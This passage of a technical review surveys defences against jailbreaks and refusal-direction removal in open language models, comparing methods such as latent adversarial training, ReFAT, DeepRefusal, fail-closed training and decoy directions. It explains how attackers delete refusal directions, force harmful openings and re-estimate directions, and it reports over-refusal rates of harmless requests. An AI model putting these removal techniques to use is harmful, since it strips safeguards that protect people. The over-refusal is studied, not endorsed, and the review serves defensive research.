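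Rerouting doesn't specify what the model should do instead of giving the harmful answer, so the model may break off into incoherent text. This is safe but unhelpful to someone whose harmless request triggered the rerouting. Zou and colleagues considered turning the activations towards a refusal direction but left that for later work.

### A comparison with sparse autoencoders

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, later tested LAT and rerouting on newer models and compared them with a defence that corrects the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights.

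Their defence uses a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Joad and colleagues used to break activations into features. An encoder calculates the feature values (65,000 to 131,000 of them in this study, nearly all zero), and a decoder turns them back into an approximation of the activation:

features z = σ(Wh + b); reconstructed activation = W′z + b′

Here h is the activation, σ is a function that sets most features to zero, and W, b, W′ and b′ are learned numbers. Each feature tends to be more specific than a single number in the activation, so changing a feature should have fewer side effects.

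Assogba and colleagues wrapped harmful requests in five known jailbreak templates. They compared the features on each request's words with and without the template, and kept the features that shifted consistently. One feature in a Llama model, which responds to text about legal limits on speech, averaged 11.9 on the plain requests and 2.7 inside the templates. At run time, the defence adds the average difference, here 9.2, multiplied by an adjustable strength. This pushes the activations back towards those of the plain request, which the model would usually refuse.

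Jailbreaks seem to mostly suppress these features. All 25 top-ranked features in the Llama model were weaker inside the templates, and 19 disappeared. This fits the earlier finding that jailbreaks weaken the refusal direction, but the features are hard to interpret. For example, the description of one of the 25 is about health-conscious drinks.

The researchers tested four models on 12 jailbreak methods, seven of which they had not used to choose the features. Their safety score is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the answers. Their utility score averages measures of general knowledge, instruction following and fluency. The table gives safety first and utility second. "Mild" steering is the safest setting that lowers none of the three utility measures by more than ten points, and "strong" steering is the safest setting regardless of how much they fall.

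| Model | No defence | LAT | Rerouting | Mild steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 53.9 / 74.2 | 91.3 / 65.5 | 83.2 / 34.6 | 63.3 / 70.7 | 99.6 / 32.4 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 56.2 / 84.4 | 99.3 / 60.8 | 87.4 / 36.8 | 70.5 / 80.5 | 98.9 / 21.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 67.5 / 84.2 | 99.8 / 35.9 | 74.3 / 84.4 | 74.1 / 80.3 | 99.3 / 31.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 53.3 / 84.7 | 79.5 / 83.1 | 86.2 / 50.7 | 70.4 / 79.5 | 99.2 / 36.5 |

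LAT made every model much safer, but its effect on instruction following varied widely. On Qwen it beat mild steering on both scores. On Llama it nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the score for instruction following fell from 84.5 to 17.4 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues had seen almost no such damage in a similar Llama model. Assogba and colleagues describe a single set of LAT settings for all four models, including the layers and a limit of 6.0 on the length of the disturbance. A disturbance of that length may disrupt some models much more than others, so tuning the settings for each model might narrow the gap.

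Assogba and colleagues say their method matches LAT's safety on Llama with much better utility, but the two settings in the table don't show this. With mild steering, Llama is far less safe than with LAT, and with strong steering, its utility is slightly lower. The method allows many settings in between, and one of those might support the claim. Their evidence is stronger against ordinary steering, which adds an average difference to the activation without using an autoencoder. Within the same ten-point allowance, ordinary steering didn't improve Llama's safety.

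Rerouting scored low on utility partly because the study's judge rated the fluency of answers to harmful requests, where rerouting can be expected to produce gibberish. On Qwen, fluency fell to 1.9 per cent, but instruction following fell by only 3.2 points and general knowledge by 1.1, so a user with harmless requests might hardly notice the difference. On Llama, rerouting did not reduce utility, but it raised safety by less than seven points. Zou and colleagues reported a much stronger result for Llama 3, although their attacks and scoring were different.

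An adaptive attack was much harder to resist. A second model revised each prompt up to 20 times in response to the answers. Without a defence, the four models had safety scores of 17 to 22, and mild steering raised Llama's score only to 32. Assogba and colleagues list scores against this attack for the two kinds of steering but not for LAT or rerouting, so it is unclear which method would resist it best.

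For any one setting, the steering correction adds the same vector to every ordinary token at one layer, so it takes very little compute. Like a probe, it protects only a hosted model, whereas LAT and rerouting remain in place after an open release.

### From synthetic disturbances to real attacks

Training on artificial disturbances gives some protection against real prompts. This makes sense because a prompt can affect later layers only through the activations it produces. A model that withstood every disturbance within the limit would also withstand any prompt whose whole effect at the disturbed layer stayed within that limit.

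Many prompts may change activations by more than LAT's limit allows. A jailbreak can add hundreds of tokens, and later positions draw on them through attention, whereas LAT only shifts the activations of existing tokens. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed activations at the prompt's tokens but not the answer's, and their Llama 3 model remained most vulnerable to the forced opening, which tampers with the answer. That may be a coincidence, since forced openings also worked best on the original model. On the other hand, Casper, Schulze and colleagues point out that no real input can produce some of the activations LAT creates, so part of the training may defend against attacks that can't occur through prompts. It would be useful to measure how far real jailbreaks move the activations and compare that distance with the limit.

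An attacker with the weights can use any disturbance, including those that exceed the limit or that no prompt could cause. In the worked example, training moved the activation to (3.2, 2.6), which is safe against any disturbance of length 2.5. Direction removal would subtract the activation's score, 4.0, times the direction (0.6, 0.8), which is a change of length 4. The score would then be zero and the model would no longer refuse. Resisting disturbances within the limit is therefore weak evidence that a model can resist direction removal, which Brugere and colleagues tested separately.

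Length is also a crude measure of how strong a disturbance is. If training doubled the activation (2, 1) to (4, 2), the score would rise to 4.0 and the model would pass the same test, even though an attacker could double the disturbance too. Activations also vary more along some directions than others, so a shift of a given length can be ordinary in one direction and extreme in another. Casper, Schulze and colleagues adjusted the limit for this and saw no clear difference. When Sheshadri and colleagues made a similar adjustment for unlearning, it removed less of the targeted knowledge but preserved more of the model's general ability. Neither result gives developers a principled way to choose the limit.

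Even within the limit, the search may miss the worst disturbance. Assogba and colleagues used 16 steps per search and Xhonneux and colleagues used 10. Short searches keep the compute needed for training manageable, but an attacker who searches longer could find a disturbance that training missed. A developer can test for this weakness after training by running longer searches at other layers and raising the limit until the model complies. The limit at which the model fails is more informative than whether it passes at the limit used in training. Coalson and Hong avoid choosing a limit by removing measured directions entirely during training, however much of the activation lies along them.

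## Training with the measured refusal direction removed

Removing a measured direction takes one small calculation per activation, whereas LAT searches for a new disturbance for every prompt. The shortcut makes sense only if real attacks work by suppressing that direction. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) checked whether they do in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* before building a defence on it.

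They ran four kinds of prompt attack on three chat models with seven or eight billion weights and kept the prompts that worked. On average, each kind of attack had moved the activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. They then reran these prompts while holding the activations' score along the refusal direction at its average for plain harmful requests, and all four attacks succeeded far less often. Coalson and Hong later did a similar test on a Gemma model. One kind of disguised prompt had obtained harmful answers to about 80 per cent of requests. Restoring the refusal direction reduced that rate to zero, while adding a random vector of the same length, as a control, left it at 80 per cent.

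This is more direct evidence than a similarity between directions, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. Adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse even harmless requests, so restoring it would probably also stop an attack that worked in some other way.

Yu and colleagues also argue that the refusal direction is close to the worst disturbance an attacker could apply. They compared it with 99 random vectors of the same length, and refusal directions taken from the last few layers were among the most damaging. This is a weak test, because nearly all random vectors are close to perpendicular to any direction that matters. A comparison with the disturbances that LAT finds would have been harder to pass.

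### Refusal feature adversarial training

The method, called ReFAT, uses 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and about as many harmless requests paired with useful answers. Training repeats four steps:

1. Every four updates, run 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests through the current model and calculate the difference in means at each layer.
2. On a share p of the harmful requests, remove each layer's direction from the activations.
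3. Adjust the weights so that the refusal becomes more likely, whether or not the direction is there.
4. Train on the harmless requests with the activations left alone.

The loss adds these parts together:

loss = p × (refusal loss, direction removed) + (1 − p) × (refusal loss, direction intact) + (loss on useful answers)

Each loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the desired answer, as in LAT.

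Removing a layer's own difference in means maps the average harmful activation and the average harmless activation to the same point. Suppose the average activation is (5, 5) on harmful prompts and (2, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), and the unit direction is (0.6, 0.8). Removing that direction turns the harmful average into (0.8, −0.6), and it would do the same to the harmless average. A later layer that only computes weighted sums of this activation's numbers can no longer separate a typical harmful prompt from a typical harmless one. To refuse one and answer the other, the model has to use something else, such as information at other tokens or a nonlinear pattern. As it learns to do so, the measured direction goes out of date, so Yu and colleagues keep measuring it again.

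With the refusal direction removed, the original Llama 3 model gave harmful answers 53 per cent of the time and the ReFAT-trained one 10 per cent. For Mistral the rate fell from 86 to 21 per cent, and for Gemma from 93 to 19. A Llama 3 model trained with LAT still gave harmful answers 45 per cent of the time, although it resisted optimised text slightly better than the ReFAT model did. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed within one point of the original models' scores.

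ReFAT needs on average 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass through the model per update, compared with 11 of each for LAT. (A forward pass computes the output, and a backward pass computes how to change the weights or the disturbance.)

With the direction removed, the trained Llama model often began in a friendly tone, as if about to comply, and then refused. It failed on some prompts that led it to answer in another language or in heavy slang. Yu and colleagues point out that the harmless prompts they used to estimate the direction contained little of either, and suggest using more varied ones. The choice of prompts therefore matters in training as well as in measurement, as Joad and colleagues' experiments would suggest.

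### Random removal and forced openings

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, describe a variant called DeepRefusal that makes the removal random. For each harmful or harmless training example, the procedure picks each layer with probability p, then picks each token within that layer with probability p:

h′ = h − Q × M × (r̂ · h) r̂

Here h is the activation and r̂ the unit refusal direction. Q is 1 if the procedure picked the layer, M is 1 if it picked the token, and each is otherwise 0. At p = 0.5, the procedure removes the direction from about a quarter of the activations. It makes separate random choices for the residual stream and for the outputs of attention and the feed-forward network. The model therefore has to recover its refusal after many different partial removals of the direction.

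The second addition trains the model to resist forced openings. In some training examples, the answer already begins with 20 to 25 tokens of harmful text, and the model must learn to stop and refuse. The two additions protect against different attacks. When Llama 3 was trained with forced openings but without removing the refusal direction, it gave harmful answers 78 per cent of the time once testers removed that direction. When it was trained with the direction removed but without forced openings, forced openings succeeded 84 per cent of the time. With both additions, each attack succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time in the main test.

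The probability p also determines how often the model refuses harmless requests. Xie and colleagues measured this on requests that sound dangerous but aren't, again with Llama 3. The figures are percentages.

| p | Harmful answers after direction removal | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 79.7 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 73.5 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.0 | 40.5 |
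| 1 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

Protection appears suddenly between 0.3 and 0.5, possibly because at 0.3 the procedure leaves about 91 per cent of the activations intact, so the model can still rely on its old mechanism. Above 0.5, removing more adds little protection but causes many more false refusals.

Some attacks still succeeded often, despite the abstract's claim of a 95 per cent reduction in attack success. A Llama 2 model gave harmful answers 37 per cent of the time after its refusal direction was removed, and requests disguised as code succeeded 74 per cent of the time on a Mistral model.

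DeepRefusal measures the direction only once, before training. When Xie and colleagues tried re-estimating it during training, as ReFAT does, attacks that removed the direction succeeded 76 per cent of the time. Using a separate direction for each layer, as ReFAT also does, worked no better. Xie and colleagues explain that the re-estimated directions were unstable and often failed the addition and removal tests. That could happen if training changes how the model represents refusal in a way the difference in means doesn't capture, so that the procedure removes a direction that no longer affects refusal.

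This is hard to reconcile with the success that Yu and colleagues report. The two teams used different judges and different versions of the removal attack, and the same original Llama 3 model gave harmful answers 53 per cent of the time in one study and 93 per cent in the other. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because it has no official code and they could not reliably reproduce its results. For now, the figures reported for ReFAT deserve less weight than those for defences that other teams have rerun.

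### Correcting false refusals afterwards

These methods usually cause over-refusal. In *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) try to reduce it in two ways. They remove only part of the difference in means during training, and when the model is in use they correct activations that look like a mistaken refusal.

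For the first part, they pair harmful requests with harmless ones and measure how much the difference in each number of the activation varies from pair to pair. If three pairs differ by (2, 5), (2, −3) and (2, 4), the average difference is (2, 2), but the first number differs by 2 every time while the second difference ranges from −3 to 5. A mask selects the 30 per cent of numbers whose differences vary least. Training then subtracts 0.6 times the average difference from those numbers, which in this example means 1.2 from the first number and nothing from the second.

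This is meant to preserve information unrelated to refusal. It may not do so reliably, because concepts are usually represented by combinations of many numbers. The mask also ranks numbers by variation alone, so it would keep one that is always near zero and carries no information about harm.

The correction uses linear probes, one for each of several layers, trained to tell harmless requests that sound dangerous from ordinary harmless ones. If a probe's score is too high, the system moves the activation along the probe's direction just far enough to bring the score down to a target:

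shift = (target score − current score) / length of the probe's weight vector

With weights (0.6, 0.8), which have length 1, the activation (2, 1) scores 2. To bring the score to a target of −3, the system adds −5 times the weights to the activation, which gives (−1, −3).

Without the correction, the masked training made a Mistral model refuse 83 per cent of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests. The correction reduced this to 45 per cent, still twice the original model's 22.5 per cent. For Gemma, the correction reduced refusals from 48.5 to 33 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for the original model. For Llama 3, Yi and colleagues report 52 per cent without the correction but two different figures with it, 26.2 and 36.2 per cent. When they reran ReFAT, the model refused 29.2 per cent, so the new method improves on ReFAT here only if the lower figure is correct.

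The correction also seems risky. It pushes activations towards those of ordinary harmless requests, which is what a jailbreak tries to do. The probes weren't trained on truly harmful requests, so such requests might set off the correction too. On Mistral, the strongest prompt attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time without the correction and 26 per cent with it. On Llama 3, however, the correction reduced the attack's success rate from 68 to 14 per cent, which the study doesn't explain. On another collection of harmful requests, the same attack succeeded against the corrected Llama model 63 per cent of the time.

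These were all tests with prompts, and the correction, like a probe, can protect only a hosted model.

### Removing every direction found so far

Coalson and Hong object that ReFAT and DeepRefusal both harden a model against losing one direction. They want it to have several, so that refusal survives when any of them fails. They call this fail-closed alignment, after safety systems that block access when a part breaks. Their training runs in up to ten rounds:

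1. Search for a direction that controls refusal in the current model, using the optimisation method of Wollschläger and colleagues with the difference in means as a starting point.
2. Add it to the list of directions from earlier rounds.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests with everything on the list removed, at every layer and token.
4. Start the next round with the retrained model.

Step 3 needs a way to remove several directions at once. Together, the directions define a span, which is the set of all their mixtures. The procedure first finds an orthonormal basis for the span, meaning a set of perpendicular vectors of length 1 that have the same mixtures. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix Q, the removal is:

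h′ = h − QQᵀh

Here Qᵀh contains the activation's coordinate along each basis vector, and multiplying by Q gives the part of the activation that lies in their span.

Suppose the activation is (3, 4, 5) and the directions are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). The first direction already has length 1. Subtracting the second direction's component along the first leaves (0, 1, 0), so the basis is (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The activation has components 3 and 4 along these, and removing both leaves (0, 0, 5), which has no component along either original direction.

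Removing the original directions one after the other would not work, because they aren't perpendicular. Removing (1, 0, 0) from the activation (3, 4, 5) leaves (0, 4, 5). Removing (1, 1, 0) from that subtracts (2, 2, 0) and leaves (−2, 2, 5), which again has a component along the first direction. Calculating both removals from the original activation and subtracting them together also fails, because subtracting (3, 0, 0) and (3.5, 3.5, 0) counts the overlap twice and leaves (−3.5, 0.5, 5). In either case, the model could still use part of a direction that training was supposed to remove.

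For a harmful request x with a refusal y, the safety loss is:

safety loss = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, earlier tokens of y; span removed)

The sum runs over the tokens of the refusal. For harmless requests, nothing is removed, and a second loss keeps the new model's predictions close to the original's:

utility loss = Σ KL(original model's next-token probabilities ‖ new model's)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over the possible next tokens, where p is the original probability and q the new one, and it is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. If the original model gave two tokens 80 and 20 per cent and the new one gives them 50 per cent each, the divergence is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or about 0.19. Training minimises the safety loss plus λ times the utility loss, with λ = 1. In a small Gemma model,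 setting λ to zero reduced attack success to 0.1 per cent but made the model refuse most harmless requests in the test.

The training set has 5,000 harmful prompts and 4,700 harmless ones, including 200 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The original model writes nearly all the answers, so that training changes when the model refuses but not its writing style. Training on another model's answers gave clearly worse results. Each update takes about two forward and two backward passes, which is more than ReFAT needs but far fewer than LAT needs.

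### Results against prompts

Coalson and Hong tested five chat models with 2 to 14 billion weights, using six kinds of jailbreak and usually 200 harmful requests. Three of the attacks optimised their prompts against each defended model, which is a harder test than reusing old prompts. The table gives percentages averaged over the five models.

| Training | Attack success | Ordinary requests answered | Dangerous-sounding harmless requests answered |
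|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 28.4 | 98.4 | 92.4 |
| Refusals after forced openings | 11.1 | 96.8 | 58.8 |
| Continuous attacks on the input | 4.5 | 94.7 | 46.4 |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3 | 94.2 | 59.6 |
| LAT | 2.1 | 94.0 | 61.2 |
| Fail-closed | 1.6 | 97.5 | 79.6 |

Benign compliance, averaged over the last two columns, is 88.5 per cent for the fail-closed models and between 70 and 78 per cent for the other four defences. This advantage is more convincing than the one in attack success, where the fail-closed models lead LAT by 0.44 percentage points, a difference that narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.051). The fail-closed models still refuse about a fifth of the dangerous-sounding requests, and the Llama 2 model refuses more than half, though this test has only 50 prompts per model.

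Some attacks also succeed more often than average. One kind of disguised request still succeeded 21.5 per cent of the time on the larger Gemma model, although LAT and DeepRefusal stopped it completely on the same model. Repeated attempts also raise the success rate. When the testers tried thousands of random variations of each request on two fail-closed models, they obtained harmful answers to 12 per cent of the requests on one and 14 per cent on the other.

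Most of these models date from 2023 and 2024. Coalson and Hong also tried Granite 4.1, a 2026 model from IBM with eight billion weights. Fail-closed training reduced attack success from 46 to 1.9 per cent, and the model still answered every harmless request that sounded dangerous. DeepRefusal reduced attack success to 0.7 per cent, but the model answered only 38 per cent of those harmless requests. Neither test included models that reason before they answer, and Coalson and Hong caution that the method may not work on them because they may represent refusal differently.

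### Testing the backup directions

A model can have a low attack success rate without the backup ways of refusing that training was meant to produce. The best evidence for these backups comes from the Llama 3 model, whose harmful answers rose only from 0 to 1 per cent after Coalson and Hong removed all ten directions found in training.

As a control, the researchers trained a second model in which each round removed only the newest direction, so the model could go back to using older ones. It also ended up with several directions that could cause refusal when added. But as the researchers removed more of these directions together, harmful answers rose steadily to 97 per cent. The model therefore has to practise refusing with all the earlier directions removed to develop a backup.

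In the addition test, three of the ten directions each made the fail-closed model refuse more than 90 per cent of harmless requests, and two more made it refuse over 20 per cent. Jailbreaks weakened the five directions that are active on harmful prompts by 10 to 58 per cent. The direction weakened most varied between attacks, and no attack suppressed all five.

The experiment shows that refusal no longer depends on the measured directions, which is what matters most for defence. It does not show that the directions are causally independent, as Coalson and Hong conclude. If the model refuses nearly everything with all ten directions removed, something outside the ten must be sustaining refusal, and the test can't show that any one of the ten would be enough without the others and this unknown mechanism. Coalson and Hong also did not apply the stricter standard of Wollschläger and colleagues,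 which involves checking whether removing one direction changes the others at later layers. In training, a new direction only had to lie very slightly outside the span of the old ones.

### Does the protection depend on the estimator?

A model trained to withstand the removal of one estimate of the refusal direction might still fail when an attacker estimates the direction differently. Coalson and Hong tested four of the models with directions estimated in two ways, by difference in means and by optimisation. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful answers after removing the difference-in-means direction, followed by the percentage after removing the optimised direction.

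| Training | Llama 2, 7 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion | Gemma 2, 2 billion | Gemma 2, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 66.5 / 63.5 | 92.0 / 93.0 | 91.0 / 93.0 | 60.0 / 44.0 |
| Continuous attacks on the input | 0.0 / 3.5 | 0.0 / 13.5 | 0.5 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 25.0 |
| LAT | 7.0 / 3.0 | 51.5 / 23.5 | 56.5 / 37.0 | 0.0 / 0.5 |
| DeepRefusal | 1.0 / 2.5 | 16.0 / 37.5 | 0.0 / 22.0 | 9.0 / 6.5 |
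| Fail-closed | 1.5 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 17.0 | 0.0 / 1.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

The optimised direction often seems to be a stronger attack on a defended model than the difference in means, whichever estimator the defender used. DeepRefusal trains with the difference in means, and on the small Gemma model it stops that attack completely but lets the optimised direction through 22 per cent of the time. That could be because the defence is fitted to its own estimator, but this wouldn't explain why the fail-closed Llama 3 model, which trained with optimised directions, is also weaker against them than against the difference in means. The model trained on continuous attacks shows the same weakness, although it never had a direction removed in training. A developer who tests only with the difference in means will therefore tend to overestimate the defence.

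The method used to estimate the refusal direction made little difference to the model's safety against prompt attacks. When Coalson and Hong trained the small Gemma model using differences in means instead, four prompt attacks succeeded only 0.9 per cent of the time on average. But the model's accuracy on general tests fell by about five points more with this method, perhaps because the directions it finds overlap with concepts the model needs for other things.

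The low figures for training on continuous attacks are also surprising, since this method beats DeepRefusal on average without measuring a refusal direction. Some of this may come from the trained models refusing so often. The test also doesn't distinguish nonsense from refusal, so a defended model that writes nonsense once the direction is removed would score well too.

### Edited weights and forced openings

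Resistance to prompt attacks is poor evidence that a model will resist an attacker who has its weights, because that attacker can delete a direction that a prompt can usually only weaken. LAT is the clearest example. On Llama 3 with LAT, Coalson and Hong's six prompt attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time on average, but removing the difference in means raised harmful answers to 51.5 per cent. Xie and colleagues measured 91 per cent for LAT on the same model when they removed a refusal direction.

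The removal tests come closer to that threat. If every part of a model that writes to the residual stream is edited so that it can't write along a given direction, the effect is the same as removing that direction from all the activations. A model that passes the removal test should therefore withstand the matching edit. But the attacker can also choose another direction, delete several at once or fine-tune the model as well. Xie and colleagues explicitly leave fine-tuning out of their study.

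Coalson and Hong also tested a different kind of damage by switching off individual units that seemed to matter for safety but not for ordinary tasks. In three of the four original models, at least 85 per cent of harmful requests then succeeded, while accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by less than 8 per cent. After fail-closed training, the attack could still reach that success rate, but accuracy fell by about 19 per cent. Coalson and Hong counted successes by phrase matching, which tends to overstate them.

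Someone who runs an open model can also write the first words of its answer, so they may not need to edit the model to get past its refusals. Fail-closed training reduced the success rate of these forced openings from 50 to 22 per cent on average, but they still worked at least 83 per cent of the time on Llama 3, the same model that kept refusing with all ten of its measured directions removed. DeepRefusal, which trains models on forced openings, kept their success rate below 1 per cent on Llama 3 in its own tests, so a developer planning an open release would probably want to combine the two kinds of training.

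## Making the refusal direction hard to estimate

To delete the refusal direction from an open model, an attacker must first estimate it, usually as a difference in means. ReFAT, DeepRefusal and fail-closed training assume that the attacker will get a good estimate, and train the model to refuse without the direction. A developer can instead try to make the estimate inaccurate, so that the attacker deletes the wrong direction and the model keeps refusing.

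### Longer refusals

Most chat models refuse in the same few stock phrases. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspect that this uniformity concentrates refusal in a signal easy to isolate. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful prompts. Each refusal had a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a short ethical explanation. They then fine-tuned three small models on these refusals and on 5,711 ordinary instructions with useful answers.

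To attack each model, they calculated a new difference in means at every layer and token position of the prompt, and removed the one that reduced refusal most without making the model incoherent. The table gives the percentage of 550 harmful questions that each model refused, before and after removal.

| Model | Original | Trained on longer refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 100 / 20.7 | 100 / 92.7 |
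| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 93.1 / 15.1 | 100 / 90.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 93.8 / 13.6 | 100 / 96.7 |

Removal also did more damage to the trained models. On a general knowledge test, the trained version of the smallest Qwen fell from 59.6 to 54.4 per cent, while the original fell from 60.9 to 59.6. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal has become entangled with the model's general abilities. Removal shortened the distance between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts by 38 per cent in the original model but by only 13 per cent in the trained one, so the trained model still distinguished the two kinds of prompt.

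A simpler explanation may be that measurements at the end of the prompt miss a refusal signal that forms later, during the answer. A trained model begins its answer to a harmful request with an overview, much as it would begin an ordinary answer, and refuses afterwards. If the signal does form during the answer, an attacker who measured it then would get a better estimate of the refusal direction.

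The refusal rates may also be too high, because they are based on how many answers a judge model rated safe, and a neutral overview with no refusal after it could count as a refusal. Some of the gain may come from the extra safety training, since the study compares the trained models with the originals and not with models trained on short refusals to the same prompts.

### Random substitutes for the refusal signal

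Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edits the weights directly, without further training. Some of a model's weight matrices write to the residual stream and others read from it. The method, AMRA, changes the writing matrices so that they replace the refusal signal with a random vector, called an alias. If h is what a matrix used to write, R the unit refusal direction and A the alias, the matrix now writes:

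h′ = h + (R · h)(A − R)

Suppose h is (5, 2) on a harmful prompt, R is (1, 0) and A is (0.02, −0.03). The refusal score R · h is 5, so the matrix now writes (5, 2) + 5 × (−0.98, −0.03) = (0.1, 1.85). Later layers wouldn't detect a refusal signal in this activation. Truong therefore also adjusts the matrices that read from the residual stream, so that their outputs on the altered activations match their original outputs as closely as possible.

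The results are mixed. Truong scores how inclined a model is to refuse, with higher scores meaning more inclined. Direction removal lowered Llama 3's score from 10.0 to 5.7 without AMRA and from 10.2 to 7.8 with it. The score of a Gemma 2 model with nine billion weights fell from 7.1 to −16.0 without AMRA and from 7.2 to −1.3 with it, and Truong accepts that the attack on this model still partly succeeded. The edit also cut Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 56 to 34 per cent, though Llama lost little accuracy. These scores don't measure how many harmful requests either model would answer after the attack.

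There is also reason to doubt the method in principle, because an attacker who measures the edited model can find the alias in the same way as the original direction. If the matrix used to write (1, 2) on a harmless prompt, it now writes (0.02, 1.97). The difference between the harmful and harmless outputs used to be (4, 0), or 4 × R, and is now (0.08, −0.12), or 4 × A. The alias is not necessarily fainter than R, either. Truong draws each of its numbers at random with a standard deviation of 0.025. Llama 3's activations have 4,096 numbers, so the alias has a typical length of 0.025 × √4096 = 1.6, compared with 1 for R. The protection that Truong measured might come from using different aliases in different matrices, so that no single direction fits them all.

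### Decoy directions

In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) tested three other linear edits on Llama 3, including one that rotates the refusal direction. When they re-estimated the direction on the edited model, attacks that removed it succeeded between 68 and 92 per cent of the time. Their own nonlinear method, DDO, leaves the refusal signal in place and adds a larger false one.

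The feed-forward network in each layer has thousands of units, each of which reads one pattern from the activation and writes another. DDO takes over units that contribute little to the model, makes them read the refusal direction, and has them write along a decoy direction perpendicular to it:

decoy = s × βa² / (1 + e^(−βa)) × u

Here a is the activation's score along the refusal direction, u is the decoy direction, and s and β set the decoy's strength. If s and β are both 1, a score of 3 produces a decoy of length 8.6 and a score of −1 produces one of length 0.3. The decoy therefore appears mainly on harmful prompts and dominates the difference in means.

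An optimiser adjusts the decoy directions using 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, while the original weights stay frozen. Two of its four losses preserve refusals and ordinary answers. The third simulates the attack at every step. It estimates the difference in means on the current model, removes it and penalises any change in the model's output. The fourth favours openings such as "Sorry" over "Sure", because without it the model could learn to start complying and then refuse mid-sentence.

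Most of the protection comes from this optimisation. Direction removal succeeded 85 per cent of the time on the original Llama 3, 72 per cent with random decoys, 43 per cent without the simulated attack, and 1.8 per cent with the full method. Across six model families, DDO reduced the success rate from 67–91 per cent to 8 per cent or less. One optimisation run takes about two minutes on a single graphics processor.

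Muhamed and colleagues also prove a limit on how closely the attacker's estimate can match the refusal direction:

overlap ≤ refusal signal in the measured difference / strength of the weakest direction removed

An overlap of 0 means the attacker's directions are perpendicular to refusal, and 1 means they share a direction with it. Suppose activations average (0, 0) on harmless prompts and (7, 24) on harmful ones, where 7 is the refusal signal and 24 is the decoy. The difference in means has length 25, so the overlap is 7/25 = 0.28.

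A small overlap isn't enough to preserve refusal, however. The estimated unit direction is (0.28, 0.96), and removing it from (7, 24) leaves (0, 0), because the large decoy also increases the amount subtracted. The decoy can help if it is gone by the time the refusal signal forms. An attacker usually removes directions at every layer, so removal at an early layer could delete a decoy written there. A later activation would then be (7, 0), and removing the same estimated direction would leave about (6.5, −1.9), with most of the refusal signal intact.

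The theorem doesn't cover this, but it would explain why decoys need to come before the layers that refusal depends on, at least in models where refusal depends on only a few layers. It would also explain why DDO is weaker against an attacker who keeps re-estimating the direction. Once the first removal has deleted the decoy, a new estimate can reveal the real signal. When Muhamed and colleagues re-estimated the direction after each removal on Llama 3, for up to eight rounds, they obtained harmful answers as much as 65 per cent of the time. The attack's success rate reached 58 per cent against the best trained defence in the same test, so this weakness isn't specific to decoys. DDO did better against an automated search for weight edits, which succeeded 88.7 per cent of the time on the original model and 18 per cent on the defended one.

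Several decoys protect against an attacker who removes several directions at once, but each decoy has to be weaker. For a total strength of B (the square root of the sum of the squared strengths), k equal decoys can each have a strength of B/√k. A total strength of 24 therefore allows one decoy of strength 24 or four of strength 12. When all the decoy units read the same direction, removing one direction succeeded 4 per cent of the time and removing 16 succeeded 39 per cent of the time. In a separate test, splitting the units into four groups that read slightly different directions raised the success rate of single-direction removal from 10 to 27 per cent.

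### Bait and recovery

*Bait-and-Recover* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) weakens the refusal signal where an attacker would measure it and restores it one layer later. An edit in one layer, the bait, starts out subtracting some of the refusal direction from activations that look harmful. It also adds a tag in a perpendicular direction, which an edit in the next layer, the recovery, can use to undo the change. Most of the model's computation then continues roughly as before.

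Ordinary training could undo the defence by shrinking the bait, since that is the easiest way to restore the original activations. Gao and colleagues prevent this by letting the restoration loss adjust only the recovery edits. Separate losses train the baits to make harmful and harmless prompts harder to separate, and penalise any bait that moves the activation by less than 20 per cent of its length. Training covers every other layer in one pass and the layers between them in a second. In a 36-layer Qwen model, for example, it covers layers 14 to 34.

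They tested four Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models against an automated search that tried 200 weight edits per run. They measured the lowest refusal rate that any edit achieved while keeping the change in the model's predictions on harmless prompts within a set KL divergence. With a limit of 0.10, the lowest rate averaged 16 per cent without the defence and 72 per cent with it. With a limit of 1.0, which lets the attacker distort the model more, the averages were 4 and 54 per cent. The defence barely changed general knowledge scores, but the smallest Gemma model lost about four percentage points on instruction following.

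The smaller Qwen went against these averages when the limit was 0.05. Its lowest refusal rate was 97 per cent without the defence and 78 per cent with it, so the edits may have made this model easier to attack with small changes. The defence was also weaker when the attacker used one direction for the whole model than when they used a separate one for each layer. This may be a limit of the approach. The activations that determine the model's answers have to stay close to the originals for the answers to stay the same, so the baits can't spoil every measurement.

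### Making harmful and harmless prompts overlap

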